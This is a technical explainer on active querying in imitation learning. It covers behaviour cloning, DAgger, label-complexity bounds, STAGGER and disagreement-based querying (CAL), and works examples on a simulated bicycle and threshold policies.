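# Active querying in imitation learning: how an agent can need fewer demonstrator labels before acting alone

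## Imitation learning, demonstrator labels and restarts

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the learner) learns to act by copying a person or another program (the demonstrator) that already acts well enough. The demonstrator may be a person steering a car, or a planning program that chooses well but too slowly for everyday use. Papers usually call the demonstrator an "expert", and sometimes a "teacher" or "mentor". "Demonstrator" is the plainer word, since nothing in the theory requires expertise.

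Imitation is attractive wherever people can show the right behaviour more easily than they can write down a score for it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. But the demonstrator has to supply the right action for one situation after another. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) describes the burden as GPU hours when the demonstrator is a heavy simulation, fatigue when it is a human operator, and, in safety-critical work, limits on how often anyone may interrupt. Active querying aims to reduce this burden by letting the learner choose when to ask for the demonstrator's action, instead of taking in whole performances.

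### A bicycle as a decision process

A simulated bicycle from *Active Imitation Learning* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014) illustrates most of the important ideas here. It moves at constant speed and has to stay upright for 1,000 time steps. Its *state* at any moment is nine numbers: the lean of the frame, the angle of the handlebar, how fast each is changing, the angle to the goal, and the coordinates of the two tyres. The rider has five *actions*: twisting the handlebar in either direction, shifting its weight in either direction, or doing nothing. A bicycle that falls stays down until the run ends. Shortly before it falls, the bicycle enters states in which it has not yet hit the ground but no action can save it.

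The standard model for such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a distribution over start states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. One run from a start state is an *episode*, and its length in steps is the *horizon*, T, which is 1,000 for the bicycle. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state. The demonstrator in the bicycle experiments was a hand-written policy that could keep the bicycle upright for up to 26,000 steps.

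The *state distribution* of a policy is the probability that an agent following it is in each state at a random step between 1 and T. The demonstrator is nearly always upright with a slight lean, while a beginner that always falls by step 50 spends at least 95 per cent of its steps on the ground. Much of the difficulty of imitation comes from this difference between their state distributions.

The value V(π) of a policy π is its expected total reward over an episode, which equals T times the average reward under its own state distribution. The *regret* of π is V(π⋆) − V(π), where π⋆ is the demonstrator's policy. Suppose each upright step earns 1 and each fallen step earns 0, and the demonstrator earns 1,000. A learner that rides to the end in half of its episodes and falls after 300 steps in the others earns 650 on average, so its regret is 350.

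The learner never sees the rewards, which are used only to evaluate it afterwards. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, stress that the demonstrator's policy is arbitrary. A learner with zero regret relative to a poor demonstrator therefore still performs poorly. In the related literature on online learning, such as *Improved Policy Optimization for Online Imitation Learning* (Lavington, Vaswani and Schmidt, 2022), regret instead means the gap between the learner's total loss over its training rounds and the loss of the best single policy in hindsight.

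### Copying as classification

The oldest method of imitation learning ignores the order in which states occur. The demonstrator is recorded for a few episodes, the recordings are split into pairs of state and action, and a classifier is trained to predict the action from the state. The learner searches a *policy class*, a fixed set of candidate policies, for the one that disagrees with the recorded actions least often. For the bicycle, Judah and colleagues used linear rules over twenty functions of the state (angles, their squares, some products), which makes a hundred features with five actions.

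This method is behaviour cloning, which is still in use. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) describe it as the training method behind a wide range of robot policies, including general-purpose ones that work from images and instructions in ordinary language. The classifiers are now large neural networks, but they still learn to predict the demonstrator's action from what the robot observes.

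Classification theory assumes that test cases are independent and come from the same source as the training cases, which is not true in imitation learning. A program that mislabels one photograph has no influence on which photograph comes next, but a rider's actions affect what the rider faces next. As Ross and Bagnell (2010) note in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, the learned policy affects the inputs on which it is later tested.

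Suppose the demonstrator on the bicycle corrects every lean at two degrees, so the recordings contain few leans of three degrees and none of five. The learner copies the demonstrator almost perfectly but misses one correction, and the lean reaches three degrees. The classifier has few examples of that lean, so its answer is partly a guess, and a wrong guess takes the lean to five degrees, where it has no examples. This is *compounding error*, in which a mistake leads to unfamiliar states where the learner is likely to make more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell proved that regret can then grow with the square of the horizon, though Foster and colleagues have since shown that a better training loss avoids this in many cases.

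More recordings of the same kind may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a simple linear controller to imitate a human steering a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a floating track that the kart can fall off. Extra laps by the human did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all much alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. Its demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle and so had never stood next to one.

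### DAgger

As a remedy, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects the demonstrator's actions in the states the learner actually reaches. Training starts with behaviour cloning. The learner then acts, the demonstrator gives the action it would have taken in each state the learner visited, and these new pairs are added to the old ones. The learner retrains on all the data and acts again. In some versions, the demonstrator also keeps control for a shrinking fraction of the steps. In the kart game, the learner had almost stopped falling off the track after five rounds, and after fifteen it never fell off. The Mario player learned to free itself when stuck, because the data now included positions where it had got stuck.

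DAgger's guarantee depends on how well the demonstrator can recover from the learner's mistakes, which makes the bicycle a hard case. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards, and let ε be the learner's error rate on the states it reaches itself. A run in which the demonstrator takes over after step t differs by a single action from one in which it takes over a step earlier, and that action adds at most u to the loss if the learner gets it wrong. Over all T steps, these differences add up to at most uTε. This bound is good if the demonstrator can repair a mistake within a few steps. Near the point of no return it cannot, so u may be as large as the loss over the whole remaining episode, and DAgger can lose its advantage over plain cloning.

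DAgger is not designed to save labels. The kart experiment used roughly 1,000 labelled images per round for twenty rounds, and the Mario experiment used 5,000 per round, about 100,000 in all. A planning program can supply that many, but Judah and colleagues complain that DAgger queries "quite aggressively" for a human demonstrator, with the first round alone needing about as many labels as passive imitation. Firouzkouhi and colleagues define a querying strategy as a function that takes the training history and the latest episode and returns the set of time steps at which to consult the demonstrator. Under this definition, DAgger always returns every step, and active querying is the search for strategies that return far fewer with little loss in performance.

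### Labels, queries and restarts

A *label* is the demonstrator's action for one state, and a *query* is the learner's request for one label. In *passive imitation*, the learner receives full episodes that the demonstrator has performed and labelled. In *active imitation*, the learner chooses which states to query.

To choose its queries well, the learner needs a way to find out which states exist. Judah and colleagues therefore give it a *simulator*, a program that takes a policy and a horizon and returns the sequence of states the policy would visit. The simulator returns no rewards or demonstrator actions. They assume that running it takes few or no resources, and they count only the labels. The simulator can be imperfect, but its errors will make the learned policy worse.

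Every run of the simulator begins at a fresh start state, whatever happened in the run before. This is called a *restart*, or a reset in many papers. The learner can drop the bicycle a thousand times, and the next run still begins with the bicycle upright. This assumption is easy to miss because it is part of the definition of an episode, but it is a strong one. Somebody has to pick up a physical bicycle when it falls, and some errors can't be undone.

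Even with free simulation, the learner cannot reach the states it most needs without the demonstrator's help. An active learner for photographs usually starts with a large pile of relevant unlabelled photographs. For the bicycle, the equivalent is a set of states from the demonstrator's state distribution, which the learner can only produce by letting the demonstrator ride. To find the demonstrator's state at step 400, it must first ask for the actions at the previous 399 steps. Judah and colleagues warn against avoiding these queries by treating all states as equally relevant and asking wherever the learner is most unsure. On the bicycle, they say, this tends to put queries into unavoidable falls, where every answer is equally useless and a human demonstrator would soon lose patience.

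Labels can also differ in cost. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count the cost per labelled state, as active imitation requires, but let an answer to a query cost C times as much as a state-action pair from a recorded demonstration, with C at least 1. If C is 3, replacing recorded pairs with half as many answers to queries raises the total cost by half.

There is some reason to expect C to be above 1 when the demonstrators are people. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by feeling how the vehicle responds, and that they give worse labels when someone else is in control. In their driving experiment, DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner controlled the vehicle more of the time. They suspect that the human's labels had deteriorated. The curves are consistent with this, but they did not test the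 labels directly.

### What does not count as a query

The remedy of Kelly and colleagues, HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), is close to the reverse of active querying because the human decides when to provide labels. The human watches the learner drive, takes the wheel whenever the situation looks unsafe, steers back to safety and returns control with a button. Only these recoveries enter the data. After training on the same number of labels, HG-DAgger's policies left the road and hit other cars less often than DAgger's, so the labels seem to have been good. But the human has to watch all the driving, even when it produces no labels, and a label count doesn't include this effort. Kelly and colleagues also rule the method out where a human can't spot danger and react to it quickly. *Physical AI* classifies such takeovers separately from interventions that the robot requests. Requested interventions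 belong with active querying because the robot chooses when to ask, even if the human answers with a stretch of driving instead of a single action.

Questions about rewards or preferences, such as "How bad is it to leave the road?" or "Which of these two rides was better?", concern the goal of the task. The learner must still plan which actions will achieve that goal. Judah and colleagues object that this requires a model of how the world responds and an efficient planner, and that both are often unavailable in large problems. Some systems combine such questions with requests for labels. In work by Cohn and colleagues, for instance, the learner can choose to ask about the reward, the dynamics or the best action in a given state, and only the last is a request for a label.

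A learner may also request a whole new demonstration. In 2012, Silver and colleagues did this for a navigating robot, which picks a start and a goal so that the demonstrator's route will probably cross unfamiliar ground. *When and What to Teach* (2026) presents a recent version for programs that operate websites. After a failure, the program decides whether to request a demonstration by estimating from past outcomes whether the teacher could solve the task at all. In both cases the learner selects the task, but the demonstrator has to label every step, including the many that the learner could have predicted. In the bicycle example, one such request would use 1,000 labels, most of them for moments when the bicycle is riding steadily.

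### How many labels are enough

The *label complexity* of a method is the number of labels that suffices for regret of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Take ε = 50 and δ = 0.05 on the bicycle, and suppose a theorem says that 2,000 labels suffice. Then, if one repeated the entire training many times, at least 95 per cent of the resulting learners would lose no more than 50 upright steps per episode, on average, against the demonstrator. The δ covers bad luck during training, such as an unrepresentative set of start states. It does not mean that a trained learner crashes in one ride out of twenty. (Papers also use ε for a classifier's error rate, as in the DAgger bound above. The two are different quantities, and much of the theory consists of converting one into the other.)

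A learner can always get N complete demonstrations by querying at every step of N episodes, which takes N × T labels. This is the baseline that active querying has to beat. For twenty rides of the bicycle, it is 20,000 labels.

If the demonstrator's policy could be any function, no finite number of labels would be enough, because a label for one state would give no information about any other. The theorems therefore start from a limited policy class, and most of them assume *realizability*, meaning that the demonstrator's policy belongs to the class. Suppose the class consists of all rules of the form "twist the handlebar right when the lean to the right exceeds c degrees, otherwise left". Realizability then holds if the demonstrator switches at two degrees, but not if it also takes the speed of the lean into account.

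Under realizability, the learner can discard any policy that disagrees with even one label, because that policy is not the demonstrator's. Without this assumption, the best available policy may disagree with some labels, so the same rule could wrongly discard it.

How often realizability holds is debatable. Lavington and colleagues think that modern neural networks are expressive enough to represent the demonstrator's policy. They prove that DAgger's online-learning regret then stays below a constant however long training runs, but that it can grow in proportion to the number of rounds if the policy class is not expressive enough. A bigger network doesn't help, though, if the demonstrator sees something the learner doesn't, and Kelly and colleagues assume that a human driver does. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that the errors of behaviour cloning grew strongly with the horizon in partially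 observed tasks. Its comparison with earlier experiments suggests that the cause was a policy class that didn't contain the demonstrator's policy, more than a shortage of data. A failure of realizability is probably the first weakness to check for in results that assume it.

We still need a measure of how rich the class is. We can't use the number of policies in it, because there are infinitely many thresholds c. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of states on which a class of two-action policies can produce every pattern of actions. The lean thresholds have VC dimension 1. At any single lean, some threshold gives "right" and another gives "left", but no threshold gives "right" at one degree and "left" at three. Rules with two cut-offs, "right when the lean is between a and b", have VC dimension 2. They can produce all four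 patterns on two states, but on three states they cannot give "right" at both ends and "left" in the middle. The real bicycle has five actions, so it needs the Natarajan dimension, a generalisation that equals the VC dimension when there are only two actions.

For ordinary classification from randomly drawn examples, a finite VC dimension guarantees that a finite number of labels suffices, whatever distribution the examples come from. However, Judah and colleagues cite lower bounds which imply that no active method, in which the learner chooses its own queries, improves on passive learning for every problem of finite VC dimension. Any saving in labels also depends on the demonstrator's policy and on which states come up, and in particular on how quickly the policies not yet ruled out by the labels stop disagreeing with one another.

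## The cost of learning from full episodes

We can only tell how many labels active querying saves if we know how many passive imitation needs. For years the standard estimate for passive imitation was too high by a factor of T, the episode length, which made active methods look better than they were.

The calculations below use the same example. Episodes last T = 100 steps, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The learner chooses among |Π| = 1,000 deterministic policies, one of which is the demonstrator's. It should lose at most ε = 1 of the 100 possible points of reward, with probability at least 99 per cent (δ = 0.01).

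### The classical count

Suppose a cloned policy picks the wrong action with probability ε′ at a random state from the demonstrator's state distribution. Over T steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most ε′T. In the worst case, the learner earns no reward after its first mistake and so loses at most T. The regret is therefore at most ε′T × T = ε′T². Syed and Schapire proved this bound in 2010 for learners that train a separate policy for each time step, and Ross and Bagnell proved it in the same year for a single policy used throughout. Ross and Bagnell also found a three-state task in which the regret is of order ε′T².

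For a regret of ε, the learner needs ε′ = ε/T², which in the example is one wrong action in 10,000. With a finite class that contains the right policy, ln(|Π|/δ)/ε′ independent examples are enough to reach an error rate of ε′. But successive states in an episode resemble each other, so they are not independent. The classical analysis gets around this by using one random state from each episode, and the demonstrator may have to act for up to T steps to reach it. Each example can thus cost T labels, and the total is

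T × T²·ln(|Π|/δ)/ε = T³·ln(|Π|/δ)/ε.

In the example, this is about 11.5 million labels, or 115,000 episodes. In 2014, Judah and colleagues called T³/ε the best known figure for passive imitation and compared it with a bound for active imitation that grows only like T·log(T³/ε) under favourable conditions.

### Whole episodes as single samples

The classical count uses only one of the hundred labels collected in each episode. A better count treats the whole episode as one sample and checks whether each policy agrees with the demonstrator at every step. A policy *departs* from the demonstrator in an episode if it disagrees at any step.

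A policy that departs from the demonstrator in more than a fraction η of episodes has at most a (1 − η)ⁿ chance of agreeing throughout n recorded episodes, which is less than e^(−ηn). There are at most |Π| such policies, so the chance that any of them agrees throughout is below |Π|·e^(−ηn). Setting this equal to δ gives η = ln(|Π|/δ)/n. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy consistent with the n episodes departs in at most a fraction ln(|Π|/δ)/n of new episodes.

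The step from departures to regret is short. Start the learner and the demonstrator in the same state and let the same random events happen to both. Their episodes are identical until the learner first chooses a different action. If it never does, it earns exactly what the demonstrator earns, and if it does, it loses at most T. The regret is at most T·ln(|Π|/δ)/n, so a regret of ε takes T·ln(|Π|/δ)/ε episodes and

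T²·ln(|Π|/δ)/ε labels.

That is 1,152 episodes in the example, or about 115,000 labels instead of 11.5 million.

A factor of T can disappear even though both halves of the classical argument are tight, because they are tight for different policies. Suppose a policy errs at one step in 10,000, and its mistakes are scattered, with a single mistake in one episode out of a hundred. If each mistake ruins the episode, the regret is about 1, but a learner that checks every step will typically see a mistake within a hundred or so episodes. If the mistakes are instead bunched, so that the policy gets every step wrong in one episode out of 10,000 and is perfect in the rest, the learner will probably see no mistakes for thousands of episodes, but the regret is only 0.01. The classical argument combines the high regret of scattered mistakes with the difficulty of detecting bunched ones, and no policy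 has both.

The argument also works for infinite classes. The n episodes contain nT states, and on that many states a class of two-action policies with VC dimension d can produce at most (enT/d)^d patterns of actions, where e is Euler's number. Up to constant factors, d·ln(enT/d) replaces ln|Π|, so the bound depends on the horizon T a second time, but only logarithmically.

Judah and colleagues had already made half of this argument. They proved that a policy that matches the demonstrator over whole episodes with probability 1 − ε has regret at most εT. They used this lemma to analyse their active method but did not apply it to passive learning, so their passive label count stayed at T³/ε.

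### Cloning with log loss

Foster and colleagues turned the episode-level argument into a general theorem about behaviour cloning. Their learner minimises the *log loss*, which is also used to train language models. This loss is the sum of ln(1/p) over all recorded steps, where p is the probability that a candidate policy gives to the demonstrator's action at that step. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the policy with the lowest log loss is the one that makes the recorded episodes, taken whole, most probable.

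If the demonstrator is deterministic and its policy is in the class, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most

8R·ln(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where n is the number of recorded episodes and R is the largest total reward an episode can bring. With R = 100, the example needs 9,765 episodes, or about 980,000 labels. This is more than 115,000 because the constants are looser, but it grows with T² in the same way, and the theorem also allows randomised policies in the class. If only the outcome counts, as with a maths problem marked right or wrong, R is 1 and the number of episodes no longer depends on T, provided that the policy class doesn't grow with T.

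Counting errors, as in the elementary argument, gives a bound of the same form, but Foster and colleagues warn that the extra factor of T can come back if training stops slightly short of the policy with the fewest errors. Under log loss, imperfect training still adds to the regret, but without that factor.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by varying the horizon from 50 to 500 steps, with rewards rescaled so that the demonstrator always earned about 1. For Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, regret hardly changed. In the Atari game Beamrider, it fell slightly as episodes got longer. Regret rose with the horizon in a third task, in which a small language model had to close nested brackets in the right order. They attribute this rise to the policy class, since longer bracket sequences need a more complex policy. A rough measure of the demonstrator network's complexity did grow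 with the horizon.

The class is much larger if the learner trains a separate policy for each time step. With 1,000 candidates at each of 100 steps, it has 1,000¹⁰⁰ members, ln|Π| is about 690, and the episode-level count rises to roughly 7 million labels. In this case interaction helps even if one counts episodes instead of labels. Let μ be the reward lost through a single wrong action that the demonstrator then repairs, which is the quantity u in DAgger's guarantee. A task with small μ is called *recoverable*. Foster and colleagues prove that for such step-by-step classes, a version of DAgger with log loss replaces R in the bound by μ, apart from a logarithmic term. They add that practical systems nearly always use one network for all steps, so this advantage seldom applies.

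Learning from a randomised demonstrator also takes more episodes, because the regret shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. In the worst case, the learner needs on the order of T²·ln(|Π|/δ)/ε² episodes. Ignoring constants, the example again needs 11.5 million labels.

Interaction does not in general reduce the number of episodes needed when the same deterministic policy is used at every step. Foster and colleagues prove that for every n and T there is a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which every learner has an expected regret of at least c·T/n after n episodes, for some fixed constant c. This holds even if the learner acts for itself, receives a label at every state it visits and knows in advance how the environment works. It also holds when μ is 1, so that a single mistake loses at most one step's reward.

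This can happen in a simple task with two states, where the learner stays in whichever state it starts in. Each episode starts in the rare state with probability 1/n and in the common state otherwise. The two candidate policies agree on the common state and differ on the rare one. After n episodes, there is about a 37 per cent chance that the rare state has never come up. In that case the learner has to guess between the policies, and if it guesses wrong, it loses all T points in every episode that starts in the rare state. Its expected regret is about 0.18·T/n, and asking about the common state cannot reduce it.

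The lower bound concerns the worst task, but Foster and colleagues also give a task on which the right kind of interaction helps a great deal. It includes a state that the demonstrator never visits, but where its action would reveal which policy it follows. A learner that deliberately goes there can identify the policy after a handful of episodes. Cloning never sees this state and DAgger has no reason to visit it, so both still have regret of order T/n. In this example, choosing where to ask matters more than asking often, though Foster and colleagues call it "somewhat contrived".

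### Demonstrators outside the theorem

Interactive methods often beat cloning in practice, and researchers in several 2026 papers try to explain this by examining the assumptions about the demonstrator. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a demonstrator that slips, taking a random action with probability η at each step. The learner aims to match the demonstrator's performance without the slips. Learning from recordings then takes a number of episodes proportional to (1 − η)^−(T+2). At T = 100, this factor is about 3 when η is 1 per cent, about 190 at 5 per cent, and nearly 8 billion at 20 per cent.

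At a slip rate of 5 per cent, only about one recorded episode in 170 contains no slip, so the recordings rarely show the later states of a clean run. An interactive learner can go to those states and ask for labels there. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of rounds such a learner needs grows no faster than T². In their experiments, small models learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and larger ones learned to solve school maths problems. Interaction helped a lot when the demonstrator was noisy and little when it was not. Human demonstrators slip, so the T² count is probably optimistic for them. The main theorems assume that the learner knows how often the demonstrator slips and what the slips look like. A further result drops this assumption for demonstrators that are deterministic apart from their slips.

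Realizability, the assumption that the learner can represent the demonstrator, can also fail. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested its role on three sets of arithmetic and maths problems. They improved a language model by reinforcement learning, then had the original model imitate the improved one, which guarantees realizability. Plain cloning matched the demonstrator, and interaction improved neither accuracy nor training speed. When the learner instead cloned solutions from outside its model family, such as those of a much stronger model, it fell well short. That comparison did not include an interactive learner with the same outside demonstrator, so the case for interaction here rests on their theory.

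The theory covers tasks with a single step, where errors cannot compound. Imagine a demonstrator that solves 99 per cent of problems by a method too hard for the learner and 1 per cent by a simpler one. Nearly all of its recordings are useless to the learner. An interactive learner can produce its own attempts at the simple method and find out how probable the demonstrator considers them. (In this setting an answer to a query is a probability for the learner's attempt, which is different from a label.)

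Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, go further and require the learner to represent only the demonstrator's value function, meaning the expected future reward after each action in each state, rather than its policy. The value function can be much simpler than the policy, for instance if the demonstrator chooses between equally good actions by a complicated rule. They prove that a learner can succeed under this weaker condition by interacting, but not from recordings alone unless the number of recordings grows with the number of states or the complexity of the policy class. In their experiments, the advantage over both cloning and DAgger was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the demonstrator's. However, the theorem's bound on the number of queries is too large to be of much use as a label count, because it is proportional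 to T⁵ times the fourth power of the maximum reward, which comes to more than 10¹⁸ queries for the example.

Interaction does not always help when realizability fails. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) found it unlikely that any efficient method that learns from recordings could avoid a loss proportional to T in the worst case, and left open whether interaction could avoid it. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, then found a setting in which recordings do just as well as interaction. Their learner aims for episodes that the demonstrator might plausibly have produced, and it sees the demonstrator's action probabilities. Recorded episodes then give the best possible rate even if the demonstrator is outside the class. If the learner sees only the probability of the action taken, interaction can require more episodes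 than recordings do, because questions about the learner's own actions may never reveal which actions the demonstrator prefers. However, the result requires the demonstrator to give some probability to everything the candidate policies might do. It does not directly apply to the T² count, because a deterministic demonstrator does not meet this requirement.

Continuous actions cause a different problem, because the episode-level argument holds only if the learner matches the demonstrator exactly. A learner that outputs a steering angle will practically never do so, and it therefore departs from the demonstrator in every episode. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that small errors can then grow exponentially with the horizon. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can prevent this. The simulated bicycle avoids the problem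 because it has five discrete actions, but a real bicycle may not, since its rider can turn the handlebar by any angle.

### Labels counted one at a time

In the two-state task, the learner may need n episodes to encounter the rare state, but it then needs only one label to identify the right policy. The lower bound therefore limits how many episodes interaction can save, but not how many labels. The number of labels matters more when episodes are easy to simulate and the demonstrator's time is limited.

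Li and Zhang base their reply to Foster and colleagues on this difference. Their method, STAGGER, is a version of DAgger that asks for one label per episode. In the simplest case, all candidate policies are deterministic. The learner keeps every policy that agrees with the labels so far, and at each step it follows one of these policies, chosen at random. After the episode, it picks one of the visited states at random, asks for the label there and discards the policies that disagree with it.

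Suppose a fraction f of the survivors agrees with the demonstrator at the queried state. The learner errs there with probability 1 − f, and the label shrinks the set of survivors to a fraction f of its size. Since the demonstrator's policy always survives, the set can shrink by a factor of at most |Π| over the whole of training, so the learner cannot be badly wrong very often. More exactly, 1 − f is at most ln(1/f), and the terms ln(1/f) add up to at most ln|Π|. The luck of which states come up adds 2·ln(1/δ). Dividing by the number of queries N gives the average error rate on the learner's own states. As in DAgger's guarantee, multiplying this rate by μT bounds the regret, which is at most

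μT·(ln|Π| + 2·ln(1/δ))/N.

This applies to a mixture policy, which randomly picks one of the N policies from training at the start of each episode.

Let C be the number of recorded labels that one query counts as. For the example, the table gives the number of queries and the highest C at which STAGGER's total is still below the episode-level count of 115,000 labels.

| Cost of one mistake, μ | Queries needed | Highest C at which STAGGER is cheaper |
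|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 71 |
| 5 | 8,100 | 14 |
| 20 | 32,000 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 161,000 | none (C is at least 1) |

Li and Zhang's general condition is that C is much smaller than R/μ. The advantage at small μ does not come only from comparing two upper bounds. The lower bound of Foster and colleagues holds for a task with μ = 1, on which passive imitation needs on the order of T/ε episodes and T labels in each. STAGGER needs a similar number of episodes but only one label in each, so the two results are compatible.

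The advantage disappears when mistakes are hard to recover from. The bicycle, with its point of no return, belongs in the last row of the table. If the learner's policy class does not contain the demonstrator's policy, μ also multiplies an error that more labels cannot remove. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, restate a bound from the original DAgger analysis for this case. If even the best policy in the class disagrees with the demonstrator on 1 per cent of the states that come up in training, the bound cannot fall below 0.01·μT. In the example, that is 1 point of regret for μ = 1 and 20 points for μ = 20.

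The savings in experiments are much smaller than those in the table. Li and Zhang compared STAGGER with cloning on four simulated bodies that learn to walk or hop, in episodes of 1,000 steps. With half the labels, STAGGER did at least as well as cloning on several bodies, and they suggest that it would be worth using on the two-legged walker even at C = 3. It gained less on the two easier bodies, Ant and Hopper. Foster and colleagues had found that cloning does hardly any worse on the walker when episodes are longer, which leaves little for interaction to improve, so small savings are not surprising. The actions in these experiments are also continuous, so strictly speaking neither theorem applies.

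A learner can also combine recorded episodes with queries. Li and Zhang's second method, WARM-STAGGER, starts from a few recorded episodes, discards the policies that contradict them and then queries the demonstrator. They construct a task in which the demonstrator walks along the edge of a cliff and occasionally steps onto a safe slope. A wrong action on the edge is fatal, while a wrong action on the slope leads to a resting place that the demonstrator never visits. A learner that only clones the recordings gets stuck there, because no recording shows how to leave. STAGGER alone keeps falling off the cliff before it has learned much. Recordings of the edge plus a constant number of queries are enough to match the demonstrator exactly. On the four simulated bodies, with each query counted as two recorded labels, the combination outperformed either method alone when the share of recordings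 was well chosen.

STAGGER chooses the state for its one query per episode at random. In the two-state task, it would therefore ask about the common state in episode after episode. Both candidate policies agree there, so the answer cannot rule out either.

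## Asking only where the remaining policies disagree

A learner in the two-state task can avoid such wasted questions by checking, before each query, whether the policies it has not yet ruled out choose different actions in the state it would ask about. If they all choose the same action, and one of them is the demonstrator's (the realizability assumption), that action must be the demonstrator's answer, so the learner doesn't need to ask.

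Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, proposed this rule for ordinary classification, where examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. They separated drawing a state, which takes little effort, from asking for its label, which takes more. In speech recognition, for instance, recordings are plentiful, but labelling the segments is laborious.

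Let ε be the highest acceptable error rate, where the error rate is the probability that the learner's policy and the demonstrator's choose different actions in a newly drawn state. A passive learner, which asks for a label in every state drawn, needs on the order of 1/ε labels. Asking only where the remaining policies disagree can reduce this to the order of log(1/ε), but only for some policy classes, demonstrators and state distributions.

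### The algorithm

The *version space* is the set of policies in the class that agree with every label seen so far. The *disagreement region* consists of the states on which at least two policies in the version space choose different actions. The algorithm, usually called CAL after its authors' initials, works as follows:

1. Start with the whole policy class as the version space.
2. Draw a state.
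3. If the state lies in the disagreement region, query it and remove every policy that disagrees with the label. If not, ask nothing.
4. Go back to step 2 until the label budget runs out, then return any policy in the version space.

The demonstrator's policy is never eliminated, because it matches every label. Skipping a query doesn't change which policies remain, since all the remaining policies already choose the right action there. After m draws, CAL therefore has the same version space as a passive learner that requested all m labels.

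The learner can test whether a state is in the disagreement region without listing the version space. It searches for a policy that fits all the labels so far and chooses "left" in that state, then for one that fits them and chooses "right". If both searches succeed, the state is in the region. For linear rules, each search is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. For richer classes, the learner usually has to approximate the region. Cohn and colleagues point out that the two kinds of approximation error have different consequences. A learner whose region is too large requests some needless labels, while one whose region is too small may never ask about states on which it is wrong.

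### Fifteen labels instead of a thousand

In this version of the lean-threshold example, leans are drawn uniformly between 0 and 10 degrees, and the demonstrator switches from "left" to "right" at 2 degrees. Once the learner has seen "left" at 1.6 and "right" at 2.9, the remaining thresholds and the disagreement region both lie between these two leans. If the next lean is 7 degrees, CAL skips it. If it is 2.2 degrees, CAL requests a label, the demonstrator answers "right", and the region shrinks to between 1.6 and 2.2.

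CAL requests a label for draw n only if its lean falls in the gap that earlier draws left around the threshold, which makes it the closest draw so far on its side. At most two of the first n draws can be the closest, one on each side, and each of the n draws is equally likely to have come last. So the probability that draw n needs a label is at most 2/n.

Over 1,000 draws, these probabilities add up to 2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000), or about 15 labels on average (14 if the first probability is capped at 1). A passive learner needs all 1,000 labels to reach the same gap, which on average contains at most 0.2 per cent of future draws.

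A learner that can choose freely among the 1,000 draws needs even fewer labels. It sorts the draws by lean, asks about the middle one, discards the half that the answer settles, and repeats. This bisection takes about 10 labels. CAL needs about 50% more because it considers the draws in the order they arrive, and a random point in the gap usually splits it less evenly than the midpoint does.

CAL reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of draws. Between draws 501 and 1,000, it uses only 1.4 labels on average, which roughly halve the gap. Halving the gap again takes about 1.4 more labels but another 1,000 draws.

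### The disagreement coefficient

Thresholds are easy because the disagreement region is never much larger than the error of the surviving policies. In other classes, almost every state can have some pair of policies that disagree on it, even when each policy is nearly right. Hanneke introduced a measure of this disagreement in 2007, and *Activized Learning* (2011) describes it as the basis for the first general account of how many labels CAL needs.

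Let B(π⋆, r) be the set of policies in the class that differ from the demonstrator's policy π⋆ with probability at most r, and let DIS(B) be the states on which two policies in B choose different actions. The *disagreement coefficient* is

θ(ε) = the supremum, over all r > ε, of P(DIS(B(π⋆, r))) / r.

Suppose the leans are uniformly distributed and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A threshold that disagrees with the demonstrator's with probability at most r then lies within r of it, on either side. The leans on which at least two of these thresholds disagree form a stretch of length 2r, so θ is 2.

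Lecture notes by Cano, Rafieian and colleagues (2018), *Binary Classification*, contain a short proof of how θ governs the label count for a finite class Π. Suppose the worst surviving policy has error r. All survivors are then in B(π⋆, r), so the disagreement region has probability at most θr. The learner collects

λ = 2θ·ln(|Π|/δ)

labels from draws that land in this region. By the usual argument for passive learning, applied inside the region only, any policy that agrees with all these labels errs on at most ln(|Π|/δ)/λ = 1/(2θ) of the region. Outside the region it makes no errors at all. Its total error is therefore at most θr × 1/(2θ) = r/2.

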